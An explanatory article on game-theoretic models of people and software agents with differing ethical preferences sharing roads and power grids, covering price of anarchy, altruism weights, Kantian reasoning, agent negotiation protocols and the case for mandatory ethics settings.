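# Game-theoretic models of users and AI agents with different ethics in shared infrastructure

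## How ethical differences between users turn shared infrastructure into a game

Shared infrastructure is a system, such as a road network or a power grid, that many people use at once, so that what each of them gets depends on what the others do. The people and households who use it are its *users*, and the body that runs it and sets its rules is its *operator*. Software increasingly acts for users. For example, a car's routing system picks the road, or a home energy controller picks the hour at which the car charges. Such software is an *agent*. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is the usual tool for predicting what happens when many users and agents use the same system.

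Most game-theoretic models of shared infrastructure assume that every user wants the same sort of thing, such as a shorter trip or a smaller bill. Real users also have *ethical preferences*, or things they want for moral reasons. One driver accepts a longer trip to spare others a jam. Another refuses to let the car take a shortcut past a school, however much time it would save. These preferences affect strangers. The first driver's detour leaves the main road emptier for people who would never do the same, and their behaviour changes what the detour achieves.

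Two simple cases show the structure. In one, commuters drive from a suburb to a station and can take either of two roads. In the other, households on the same grid have controllers that decide when to draw power. The households may never meet, but in the set-up that *A Critical Assessment of Cost-Based Nash Methods for Demand Scheduling* (2013) examines, each household's bill depends on its own consumption and everybody else's.

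The commuters and the households are the *players*. A player's *strategy* is the choice they make, here a road or a charging schedule, and their *payoff* is what they get as a result of everyone's choices. People using roads and grids mostly want to save time or money, so the models usually express payoffs as costs. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

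*Investigation on Demand Side Management Techniques in the Smart Grid* (2014) describes a game between two households. The price per kilowatt-hour, in euro cents, is the square of the total load in that time slot. The first household must use 1 kWh in slot one and can move another 2 kWh. The second must use 5 kWh in slot two and can move another 2.5 kWh. If both put their movable load in slot one, the load there reaches 5.5 kWh and the price 30.25 cents. The second household then pays less if it moves its 2.5 kWh to slot three, and so does the first.

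The game has two equilibria. In one, the first household stays in slot one and the second takes slot three; in the other, they swap. If slot three is otherwise empty, the first household pays about 27 cents in the first equilibrium and 20 in the second, while the second household pays about 141 and 156, so each prefers a different equilibrium. One possible approach, according to the paper, is to pick the equilibrium with the lower total cost, which here is the first. That seems reasonable, but it is a moral choice, because the first household pays 7 cents more so that the second can save 15.

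The problem is different with thousands of households, because their combined demand can create a peak even when nobody is inconsiderate and each controller does what its user wants. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland draws on data from homes monitored by the British organisation Energy Systems Catapult and warns that cheap night tariffs could shift car charging into a dramatic new overnight peak. Samende et al. (2025), in *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, call this the herding effect, in which chargers that run independently but respond to similar price signals all switch on together.

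For crowds of this size, game theorists use the *Wardrop equilibrium*, named after the traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop. In this equilibrium, every user is too small to affect the total alone, all the routes in use take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. On roads where travel time rises smoothly with traffic, such an equilibrium always exists. But on grids, Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* that whether any equilibrium exists among selfish battery owners depends crucially on how the operator sets prices.

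### Pigou's two roads

An equilibrium is a prediction about where choices settle, and that outcome can be bad. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers must get from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. The slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it and a full hour if all of them do.

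A selfish driver takes the fast road because it never takes longer than the slow one and takes less time whenever anyone else stays off it. When everyone reasons this way, x reaches 1 and everyone spends an hour. The *social cost*, the sum of all users' costs, is 1.

If the traffic splits evenly instead, half the drivers still spend an hour, on the slow road, and half spend thirty minutes on the fast one. The social cost is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With share x on the fast road, the social cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.5, so the even split is optimal. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, which here is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

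Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, presents a proof that the highest possible price of anarchy is 4/3 for road networks of any size, provided that travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver has a negligible effect on it. Delays on real roads rise more steeply. A US Bureau of Public Roads formula that traffic engineers widely use commonly has delay growing with the fourth power of traffic, which raises Sakos's general bound to about 2.15. If each player is large enough to affect traffic alone, the worst case is 5/2 even with linear travel times.

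Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2026), in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, list power grids among the other systems where this gap arises. They also point out that if drivers did not know which of Pigou's roads was the fast one, they would use both equally, which happens to be the best split. This is awkward for anyone who builds routing software, because a routing agent is meant to supply good information, and that information lets drivers crowd onto the fast road.

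This gap is not inevitable. In an appliance-scheduling game that *Game Theoretic Methods for the Smart Grid* (2012) reviews, every equilibrium among self-interested households also minimises the utility company's total cost. The effect of self-interest depends largely on the rules of the game.

The problem on Pigou's fast road is an *externality*, the harm or benefit that one user's choice brings to others. Each additional car slightly lengthens the trip for every driver already there. The total delay it adds is x times the rate at which travel time rises with traffic, and on this road that rate is 1. When the whole town takes the fast road, each driver therefore spends 1 unit of time travelling and adds 1 unit to the other drivers' combined travel time, but a selfish driver considers only their own time. The standard remedy in economics is a toll equal to the externality, as in *Congestion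 Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026). Some users, though, take the delay to others into account without any toll.

### Three ways to write ethics into a game

The commonest method gives other people's costs a weight. A user on a road with travel time l(x) acts as if the cost were

cost = l(x) + a · x · l′(x)

where l′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic, x · l′(x) is the externality, and *a* is the *altruism level*, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the user is selfish. At 1 they mind an hour lost by strangers as much as an hour of their own. *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) uses a weight of this kind, allows it to go below zero for users who enjoy delaying others, and proves that an equilibrium exists even when every user has a different weight. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous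 Agents*, set it to 1 for autonomous cars and leave human drivers at 0.

Suppose that a quarter of the users on Pigou's roads are fully altruistic. On the fast road, they count both their own travel time, x, and the delay they add for others, also x, for a total of 2x. The selfish three quarters always take the fast road, so x is at least 0.75 and an altruist's total there is at least 1.5. The total on the slow road is only 1, so all the altruists take it, and the average travel time falls from 1 to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.8125.

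Look at who gets the benefit. The selfish users now travel in 0.75, while the altruists still take 1. They are no worse off than when everybody was selfish, but the whole gain has gone to the people who did nothing for it, and any altruist who stopped caring could save a quarter of an hour tomorrow. Whether that is unfair is one of the things on which users disagree. (Nor is the lower total guaranteed elsewhere: on some networks a partly altruistic population does worse than a wholly selfish one, the result that gives *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) its title.)

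The same weight can be applied to electricity. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) models car owners who share limited charging capacity at a price that rises with total demand. Each owner has an individual weight that measures how much a full battery matters to them compared with the bill. This weight describes need or taste, not conscience. Conscience could be added by having each owner count some fraction *a* of the increase they cause in their neighbours' bills as a cost of their own. The operator would find the two weights hard to tell apart, because an owner who badly needs to charge and an owner who does not care about the neighbours both draw a lot of power.

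Some moral views rule out an action entirely, so a weight cannot represent them. A person concerned for children's safety may refuse to drive past the school no matter how many minutes it would save. The natural model is a ban, which removes certain actions from the user's list of strategies. The routing model in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) allows such bans because each type of user can have its own set of permitted paths.

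Moral rules can also influence agents' behaviour through rewards, without strictly limiting it. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, a thesis chapter, describes a simulated neighbourhood grid in which agents consume, store, give, buy and sell energy for households under four moral rules. Under one rule, an action is immoral if it makes a household pay too much. Under another, an action is moral if it avoids trading with the national grid. The agents learn from rewards based on these judgments. The rules can conflict, since buying from the national grid on a cold evening may satisfy the rule about comfort but go against the one about sustainability.

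The third method is Kantian reasoning, based on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. A Kantian user picks the action that would have the best outcome if everyone took it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2021) gives the prisoner's dilemma as the classic application. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Kantian players compare only those two outcomes, so they cooperate.

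On Pigou's roads, the travel time is 1 if everyone takes the fast road and also 1 if everyone takes the slow road, so neither is a good rule. For games like this, Istrate proposes a *mixed* Kantian agent, who asks with what probability everyone should choose each option. On these roads, the best rule is to toss a coin. Similarly, "start when the cheap rate starts" is a poor rule for every car charger to follow, and in Britain *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* already require charge points to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds by default.

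The three methods can look alike in one setting and come apart in another. Working them through on Pigou's roads, with all the remaining users selfish, gives these social costs:

| Ethics of the non-selfish users | 25% of users hold it | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full altruism (a = 1) | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Refusal to use the fast road | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 1 |
| Kantian reasoning | 0.8906 | 0.7656 | 0.75 |

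When altruists make up a quarter of the population, they behave just like people who refuse the fast road on principle. At three quarters, some altruists use the fast road because they see it has room, while refusers still stay away. If everyone refuses, the fast road is empty and the town is no better off than it was at the start. Kantians do less good than altruists while they are few, because they choose a road by coin toss regardless of traffic. Altruists respond to what others are doing, which makes them more useful on this network but also easier to exploit.

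Kantian models have further weaknesses. Istrate proves that finding the best mixed rule is computationally intractable even in symmetric two-player games. The definition is also hard to extend to players in different positions, which matters for shared infrastructure because a house with solar panels and a flat without them cannot simply "do the same". Critics have called the reasoning magical thinking, since one driver's coin toss does not make anyone else toss a coin. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, so it is worth knowing what follows when they do. That seems right for a model meant to predict behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build the reasoning into a car.

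### Two levels of play

When agents choose roads for users, there are two games. In the upper game, users choose an agent, instruct it, or report their preferences to it. In the lower game, the agents act on the infrastructure. One move in the upper game is choosing an agent's *ethics setting*, the instruction that fixes how it weighs its user's interests against those of others.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses an example of two autonomous cars to separate failures between agents from failures between an agent and its user. Each car scores 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both choose the same road. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. If they had taken different roads, they would have scored 6 and 2, a higher total. This is a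 failure of cooperation between the agents, and it can happen even when both cars do exactly what their passengers want. If one passenger would have preferred the sea view, her car has also failed her, which is a failure of control. In this case, obeying her would also have avoided the congestion.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that telling your agent the truth is often not the best choice in the upper game. The paper studies agents that play the same game repeatedly and learn from the results. In one example, two firms, each with a production cost of 1/2 per unit, let agents decide how much to sell in a market where the price falls as total output rises. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent overproduces, the rival's agent learns to cut back, and the lying firm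 earns 1/32. When both firms misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 2/5 and earn 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest. The firms therefore face a kind of prisoner's dilemma in what they tell their agents. Drivers could be similarly tempted to exaggerate their hurry if other cars' software learned to yield to cars that drive aggressively.

*Misreporting* means telling an agent or operator something other than one's true preferences to get a better result. *Consider ethical and social challenges in smart grid research* (Robu, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) observes that if all the electric cars in a neighbourhood charge at once, they may exceed the local grid's limits. It adds that it would be natural to charge the most urgent ones first. Under that rule, an owner who is home for the night has a reason to say she leaves in an hour. Robu and colleagues would therefore reward patient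 owners with cheaper electricity.

"Most urgent first" is a *mechanism*, a rule that turns users' reports or bids into an allocation and, in some cases, payments. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Drawing lots for the charging order is strategyproof, unlike "most urgent first", because the lottery ignores what users report. It may therefore leave a nurse on call waiting behind a car that won't be used until Monday. Designing mechanisms is difficult mostly because the operator wants to use what users know without giving them a reason to distort it.

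Agents make this harder, since a guarantee that holds when users act directly may not hold when they act through agents. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid is strategyproof for people who bid directly, but Kolumbus and Nisan found that users who bid through learning agents have a reason to misreport their values to those agents. In an auction where winners pay their own bid, which is not strategyproof, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

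Ethical preferences are especially hard to verify, since an operator can check when a car left but not how much its owner cares about strangers. On Pigou's roads, this does no harm if the operator only sends self-declared altruists down the slow road, because selfish users don't want to join them and true altruists are willing to go. But the operator may find it unfair that altruists lose a quarter of an hour. If it compensates them with something worth more than that time, every selfish driver has a reason to claim to be an altruist. If it doesn't compensate them, altruists keep losing time for other drivers' benefit.

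Users may disagree about what they owe one another, and they can misstate what they believe. Five views of how to run such a system address what rule should then govern the agents that act for users, and whose ethics that rule should reflect.

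## The view that each agent should follow its own user's ethics

On the simplest view, an agent should follow the ethics of the person it acts for. A car takes the slow road if its driver would give up fifteen minutes to spare strangers a traffic jam, and the fast road otherwise. Either way, it obeys the law. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the rules that authorities lay down, and *soft ethics*, the preferences that individuals hold within those rules. Personal ethics settings cover only soft ethics.

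### Autonomy, disagreement and responsibility

People make small moral decisions whenever they use a road, such as whether to let another car merge or stay off a residential street. When software does the driving, a manufacturer or operator makes those decisions unless the user can instruct the agent. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* lists several ways automation affects people's autonomy, including their control over driving tasks and their freedom to pursue a good life. A car that overrode its owner's refusal to drive past a school would get her to the station sooner, but it would also make her take part in something she thinks is wrong.

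Defenders of personal settings also argue that nobody has the standing to settle the disagreement. The altruist, the refuser and the Kantian on Pigou's roads all have reasons for what they do, and no vote, court or philosophical proof has shown which of them is right. An operator who picks one setting for everyone takes a side and makes people who disagree act on it. A car that only minimises its own travel time also takes a moral position, with an altruism level of 0, so the operator can't avoid the problem by leaving ethics out of the software.

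The argument for letting each agent follow its own user's ethics is weaker for shared infrastructure than for private life. When a selfish user's car settings worsen a traffic jam, the other people stuck in it never agreed to those settings. Critics add that letting users choose their own settings puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. A defender can reply that the law already lets drivers be inconsiderate within limits, and that automation alone is no reason to take that freedom away.

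The remaining argument is that if a car's priorities harm someone, it should be clear who is responsible for choosing them. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets passengers choose how their car behaves when a crash is unavoidable. In altruistic mode the car favours third parties, in egoistic mode its passengers, and in impartial mode it gives everyone equal weight. The passenger makes the moral choice, and the manufacturer has to offer that choice and make sure the car carries it out.

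The knob was meant for crashes, but it can also be applied to traffic. Impartial mode corresponds to an altruism level of 1, the top of the scale, with egoistic mode below it and altruistic mode above it. Altruistic mode doesn't help on Pigou's roads. If every driver counted the delay to others twice, only a third of them would take the fast road, and the average travel time would be 0.78, slightly worse than the 0.75 that impartial drivers achieve. The responsibility argument also applies less well to traffic than it first seems to, because a passenger who picked a mode months earlier didn't know which situations it would apply to.

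In *No Wheel but a Dial*, Himmelreich (2022) asks who should decide how a self-driving car drives, and treats this as a question about institutions, separate from what the car ought to do in a crash. He rejects the existing arguments both for letting passengers choose and for imposing one setting on everyone, but uses them to work out what any good way of regulating driving behaviour would have to achieve. He cautiously supports the view, proposing a form of passenger control that meets those requirements. If he is right, the case for personal settings depends on how that control is designed, and a general appeal to autonomy is not enough.

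### A home controller that asks about dilemmas

A single dial can't fully represent most people's moral preferences, which have more than one dimension. Someone may care about the environment and about poorer neighbours, but put both aside on a freezing night. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) presents a system that learns such preferences in a simulated neighbourhood grid. A thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, describes the system in more detail.

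The neighbourhood has 20 households, 5 offices and a school, each with an agent. At every time step, an agent observes 11 quantities, such as the charge in its battery and the energy available locally. It then chooses an action, a set of six numbers that determine how it handles energy from its battery, the neighbourhood grid and the national grid. Judging programs score the action on four moral values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

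The agent gets a separate reward for each of the four values, because combining the scores into one reward would hide conflicts between them. For example, an action that scores 0.5 on each of two values has the same average as one that scores 1 and 0, although the second action sacrifices one value completely. For every action in every kind of situation, the agent keeps a separate estimate of how well the action serves each value in the long run.

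The agent uses five explorers to learn these estimates before it serves anyone. One explorer weighs the four values equally, and each of the others puts a weight of 0.9 on one value and about 0.033 on each of the rest. An explorer takes an action it knows, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the change if the weighted result beats its estimate. The small weights let an explorer that favors one value keep changes that improve only the others. For example, it keeps a changed action that does equally well on its main value and rises from 0.3 to 0.4 on the rest. The agent uses these weights only to guide the search, not to choose what it does for its user.

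For each value, the agent expresses its estimate for an action as a percentage of the estimate it would have reached if every reward had been perfect. The user then sets minimum percentages. For example, a user might ask for at least 60% on both sustainability and well-being, or else at least 80% on sustainability and 50% on well-being. An action that meets either combination is acceptable, and the agent can take it without asking. If no available action is acceptable, the situation is a *dilemma*.

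When an agent faces a dilemma, it asks its user to choose an action. Before asking, it drops every action that some other action beats on at least one value and at least equals on the rest. It then removes near-duplicates, whose six numbers all differ by less than 3%. The user picks one of the remaining actions and sets the *context* in which her choice should hold, by giving a lower and an upper limit for each of the 11 quantities. For example, she might decide that her choice for two in the morning also holds at three, but not at seven. When a later dilemma falls within those limits, the agent repeats her choice without asking.

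Users define the contexts by hand because automatic grouping failed. One attempt sorted 10,000 time steps into 1,826 groups, which would have required 1,826 questions, and a clustering algorithm kept creating new groups for dilemmas that belonged together. A better reason to leave the grouping to users is that deciding how similar two dilemmas are is partly a moral judgment. For example, a fall in comfort from 50% to 49% may matter much more to one person than to another.

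The experiments are small. To test the learning phase, Chaput and colleagues drew 20 random sets of weights over the four values and let an agent act on each for 10,000 steps. Every agent scored almost perfectly on at least one value, but all scored only around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. A user who cared most about the environment could say so clearly and still get an agent that did little for it.

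One author played the user to test the dilemmas. The agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50 steps. Two of the earliest answers created contexts that covered about 400 and 800 dilemmas. The filters cut the options in each dilemma from 45 to an average of 4.

According to the thesis chapter, all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas because the author had set thresholds that no available action could meet. The chapter calls this a sort of worst case for the number of questions, which is fair. But the agent therefore never found an acceptable action to take on its own authority, so the experiment tests the grouping of dilemmas and provides almost no evidence about the thresholds. It also can't show whether ordinary people could manage the sliders, since the only user was someone who had designed them.

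The system learns users' preferences but does not model users who misstate them. Chaput and colleagues treat people as the "source of truth" for ethics, so whatever a user enters counts as her ethics. This works as long as she has no reason to lie to her own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan's example of lying firms suggests that she may have a reason to do so when her agent shares a supply with others. A user who cares about equity might still set her equity threshold to zero if she expects this to make her neighbours' agents leave more energy for hers.

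### What happens when two agents' ethics clash

If every agent follows its own user, two of them will eventually need the same thing. Memon and colleagues let the agents negotiate. In their main example, two robots pushing passengers in wheelchairs through an airport reach a lift that fits only one robot and its passenger. One passenger, Alice, has an injured leg. The other, Bob, is elderly, and his flight is about to board.

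Each user has given their robot an ethical profile, which grades from 1 to 5 how much the user wants to give way to people in various conditions. Alice's grades for the airport are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency. The grades can differ between places, so she may be more generous in an airport than in a hospital. Each user also tells the robot which conditions currently apply to the user.

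The robots then take turns making offers:

1. Bob's robot asks for the lift and discloses one fact, that Bob is elderly.
2. Alice's robot judges the request by Alice's own grades. Bob's age counts for 2, and her own conditions, an injury and a fear of flying, count for 4. The difference is −2, so it refuses.
3. Alice's robot makes a counter-offer and discloses her injury. Bob's robot judges this by Bob's grades and refuses too.
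4. Bob's robot asks again and adds that he is about to miss his flight. By Alice's grades his claim is now worth 2 + 5 = 7 against her 4, so her robot accepts and Bob goes first.

If both robots run out of facts to disclose, they quit and fall back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

This protocol is attractive because nobody imposes an ethic on anyone. Bob gets the lift because, by Alice's own values, she should let him have it. The robots never exchange profiles, and they reveal personal facts only one at a time.

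Memon and colleagues tested it with all 45 pairs of ten invented people, running each pair four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. The robots reached agreement in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs, after 0.67 seconds on average. Sixteen pairs got different results in the two scenarios. Every outcome matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles, so the test shows that the software does what the profiles imply. The agreement rates depend on how generous the researchers made the ten characters, so they don't show how often real people would agree.

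In about a quarter of the runs, neither person's ethics required them to yield, so a common rule was needed to settle the conflict. Personal ethics can therefore settle some conflicts over a shared resource, but the operator still needs a rule for the rest, and users may disagree about that rule too.

The protocol also favours people who care less about others. Suppose that Alice lowers her grade for emergencies from 5 to 1. Bob's full claim is then worth 3 against her 4, so her robot refuses and the lift goes to whoever arrived first. Alice would otherwise have been certain to lose, but by becoming less considerate, or pretending to be, she gets the lift if she arrived first. Bob could cheat more directly by inventing an emergency, because the robots take each user's stated conditions as true. The profiles are private, so neither of them would be easy to catch.

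The protocol also handles only two robots at a time, and Memon and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. Working in pairs might be enough for a lift queue but would not be for a motorway at rush hour.

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a framework for personal software agents, replaces bargaining with a calculation. The agent takes in the values of everyone its action affects and looks for a compromise. The running example is a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank enjoys posting where he is and has promised to keep his mother Grace informed, but Harold cares a great deal about privacy.

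For each option, the agent works out how far every value of every person falls short of the best level that any option offers, and multiplies the shortfall by the weight that the person gives to that value. It then computes two totals. *S* is the sum of all these weighted shortfalls, so a low *S* means a good result overall. *R* is the largest single shortfall, so a low *R* means that nobody loses badly on anything. The final score is

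Q = k · (S rescaled from 0 to 1) + (1 − k) · (R rescaled from 0 to 1)

where *k* is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the total matters compared with the worst single loss. The agent prefers the option with the lowest Q. With *k* at 0.5, the Times Square example comes out as follows:

| Option | Total shortfall (S) | Worst single shortfall (R) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
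| Share with common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Share only with Grace | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but nearly all of it falls on Harold, so the agent tells only Grace. If *k* rises above 0.75, the total carries enough weight that the agent shares with everyone instead. The calculation includes each person's values, but somebody still has to choose *k*, and ethicists have long disagreed about whether to minimize the total loss or the worst individual loss.

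Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 students about privacy and used the answers to simulate a society of 580 agents. They compared *Elessar* with three simpler rules: follow only the agent's own user, pick the most restrictive option, or go with the majority. Average well-being was 1.31 under *Elessar* and 1.23 when each agent followed only its own user. The difference for the worst-off person in an interaction was much larger, −0.57 against −1.14. Majority voting averaged 1.28 and did slightly better than *Elessar* in a society where most people were relaxed about privacy. However, the worst-off person fared worse under majority voting than under *Elessar* in every society simulated.

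An agent that listened only to its own user did worse for the others and also lowered the average, which counts against the purest form of the view. Location sharing is an easier problem than traffic, though, because one person's post doesn't use up capacity that another person needs. Ajmeri and colleagues also concede that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. They regard this as partly unavoidable and suggest sanctions as a remedy.

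### Whether companies would build loyal agents

All of this assumes that the agent acts in its user's interests, but the company that supplies it has interests of its own. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether competition can compensate for this conflict of interest. In its model, several AI providers first commit to how their models will talk to users. Each user then picks the provider that serves her best, has a conversation with its model and chooses an action. Providers care which actions users choose, for example because they want to sell a product.

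The main result rests on a condition called *weak market alignment*, which has two parts:

payoff of provider j ≈ sum over all users i of λ(j,i) · F(j,i) + a constant

payoff of user i ≈ sum over all providers j of w(j,i) · F(j,i) + a constant

Here F(j,i) measures how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does, given the state of the world, and the weights λ and w are never negative. The first line means a provider's interest in one user doesn't depend on what other users do. The second means a user's interests are a mixture of what the providers want from her. For each user, at least one provider must have a positive weight in both lines, and any provider that counts towards her payoff must also care about what she does.

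A mixture of AI providers can be aligned with a user even if no single provider is. Suppose a driver cares equally about speed and caution. One company's assistant nudges her towards caution because the company sells insurance, and another's nudges her towards speed because the company runs deliveries. An equal mixture of the two is aligned with her.

Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition and if providers can offer each user a different model, every user gets almost as much in every equilibrium as she would from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what the providers in question all know. The proof is by contradiction. If the driver were doing worse than this in equilibrium, either company could offer her, and only her, the model that suits her best, and she would switch to it. Since neither company does so, the switch can't raise either company's payoff. But her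 payoff is a mixture of theirs, so the switch can't raise hers either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

The word "almost" covers the errors in the two approximations. The guarantee falls by twice the error in the user's line, plus twice the error in the providers' line multiplied by the sum of w/λ over the providers that count towards her payoff. That sum is larger, and the guarantee weaker, when the providers who matter most to a user care little about her. But only some of the providers in the market have to meet the condition, and the guarantee still holds if a new user with unusual preferences arrives.

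The guarantee no longer holds if providers cannot personalise their models. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users who need the same piece of information. The first provider would like to inform the first user, but it cares more about keeping the second ignorant. The second provider has the opposite preference. If they can personalise, each provider informs the user it wants to inform, and both users learn the truth. If each must offer one model to everyone, informing one user means informing both. If each provider cares twice as much about keeping one user ignorant as about informing the other, it gets a utility of 2/3 when neither says anything useful and at most 1/3 when it tells the truth, so both stay silent and the users get almost nothing.

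The guarantee can still hold for a single shared model under a stricter condition, which is that each provider's payoff is a mixture of the users' own payoffs, so that the provider does well only when users do. Some further assumptions must also hold, such as that providers can reveal everything they know. Even then, one new user can break the guarantee for all existing users.

Collina and colleagues used survey data to test whether the conditions are realistic, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of several models matched a group's answers better than the best single model, and the fit improved as they added models, though some groups remained harder to match. Errors were roughly 30 to 40% larger under the stricter condition. The test shows only that the weak condition is not far-fetched, because the models were not competing for users and the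 test measured average errors, while the theorems require worst-case ones.

The larger problem for roads and grids is that the model leaves out congestion, since a user's payoff depends on her own action and the state of the world, not on what other users do. Some ethical preferences fit this model. A refusal to drive past the school concerns only the user's own route, so competition could in principle give her a car that respects it. But the preferences of altruistic and selfish drivers do not fit, because the delay a driver causes or suffers on the fast road depends on how many others are on it. Even if competition gave every selfish driver on Pigou's roads a perfectly loyal agent, the fast road would be as jammed as before.

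## The view that one ethics setting should bind every agent

If loyal agents leave the fast road jammed, the state or the operator can take the choice of ethics setting away from users. On this view, one setting binds every car or home controller, whoever owns it, much as one speed limit binds every driver.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made the best-known case for a single binding ethics setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They considered unavoidable crashes, in which a car can either put its own occupants first or minimise the total harm to everyone involved. Much of their reasoning also applies to traffic jams and power peaks, where the harm is lost time or money.

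### From personal settings to a mandate

The argument starts from the claim that users who choose their own settings are in a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below illustrate how a user's risk of dying in traffic could depend on the settings.

| A user's own setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 2 | 4 |
| Selfish | 1 | 3 |

The selfish setting lowers a user's own risk by 1 whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each user bears a risk of 3 instead of the 2 each would bear if nobody did. The same problem arises in mixed populations. If risk rises linearly with the share of selfish users, anyone who switches to the selfish setting cuts their own risk by 1 but adds 2 to the combined risk of everyone else.

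In Gogoll and Müller's argument, as Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, some users would accept a higher risk for the greater good, but only if others do the same. When they see selfish users taking advantage of them, they gradually switch to selfish settings too.

The next premise is that informal sanctions won't stop this. Neighbours in a village can shame a driver whose car never gives way, but drivers on a motorway rarely meet twice and can't see one another's settings, and serious crashes are too rare to reveal who chose what. That leaves the law, and Gogoll and Müller think the easiest route is an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly.

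A mandate could also require every car to protect its own occupants, so the argument still has to show what the common setting should be. Nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash, so Gogoll and Müller ask each person to treat every position as equally likely. In a crash that will kill either one passenger or three pedestrians, someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 3/4 chance of dying if the car protects its passenger and a 1/4 chance if it minimises harm. A purely self-interested person would therefore choose harm minimisation.

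Hübner and White note that the economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to reach a utilitarian rule for distributing goods. A person with a 1/N chance of each of N positions has an expected utility of

(1/N) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N)

which is also the average utility of the whole group. Maximising one's own prospects and maximising the average then come to the same thing.

The weak point is the assumption of equal chances. Someone who always drives alone will be in the smaller group more often than a family of five, and someone who never drives gets little from rules that protect passengers. The operator of Pigou's roads can make the assumption true by having cars take turns on the fast road, which is not possible with deaths in a crash. Under an even split, only the drivers on the fast road gain on any one day, but with turns every commuter averages forty-five minutes.

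### Payoffs under which users cooperate without a mandate

The first premise also depends on how much users value other people's safety, which the table leaves out. Switching to the selfish setting lowers the user's own risk by 1 unit and raises other people's by 2, so it stops being worthwhile once the user's altruism level is above 1/2. If everyone is that altruistic, there is no dilemma. That level is demanding, though, because it means minding two units of strangers' risk as much as one unit of one's own.

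Many people are less generous than that but would feel bad about exploiting considerate drivers. Suppose their guilt is equivalent to 2 units of risk when everyone else minimises harm, and shrinks in proportion as fewer people do. These users will minimise harm as long as at least half of the others do. They will therefore continue if 40% of the population is always selfish, but stop if 60% is. The crowding out that Gogoll and Müller predict can happen, but it depends on how many users are always selfish and how many it takes to make the others stop minimising harm.

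If cars can see each other's settings, a car could minimise harm towards cars that do likewise and protect its own occupants against all others. Two such cars bear a risk of 2 each. When one meets a selfish car, both protect their own occupants and bear a risk of 3, so a driver among such cars who turns selfish raises their own risk from 2 to 3. This works only if cars can't fake their settings, since a selfish car that passes for a considerate one bears a risk of only 1. It also doesn't help pedestrians, who have no setting to display.

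Users might also refuse to deal with selfish ones. Suppose that avoidance is as bad for both sides as a risk of 3.5. Harm-minimisers would then avoid selfish users, because dealing with one means bearing a risk of 4. A selfish user whom everyone avoids bears 3.5 instead of 1, while harm-minimisers who deal with one another bear only 2, so none of them gains by turning selfish. The same holds for any value between 2 and 4. A car on a public road can hardly refuse to share it, but a neighbourhood energy pool could exclude a household whose controller ignores everyone else.

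When users feel guilt, can see each other's settings or can refuse to interact, universal selfishness and cooperation are both equilibria. A mandate could move users from selfishness to cooperation and might later become unnecessary. The state could also mandate less than a common ethic. For instance, it could require cars to disclose their settings truthfully but let users choose those settings. Gogoll and Müller's argument is strongest where settings are hidden and users can't avoid each other, as in most city traffic today.

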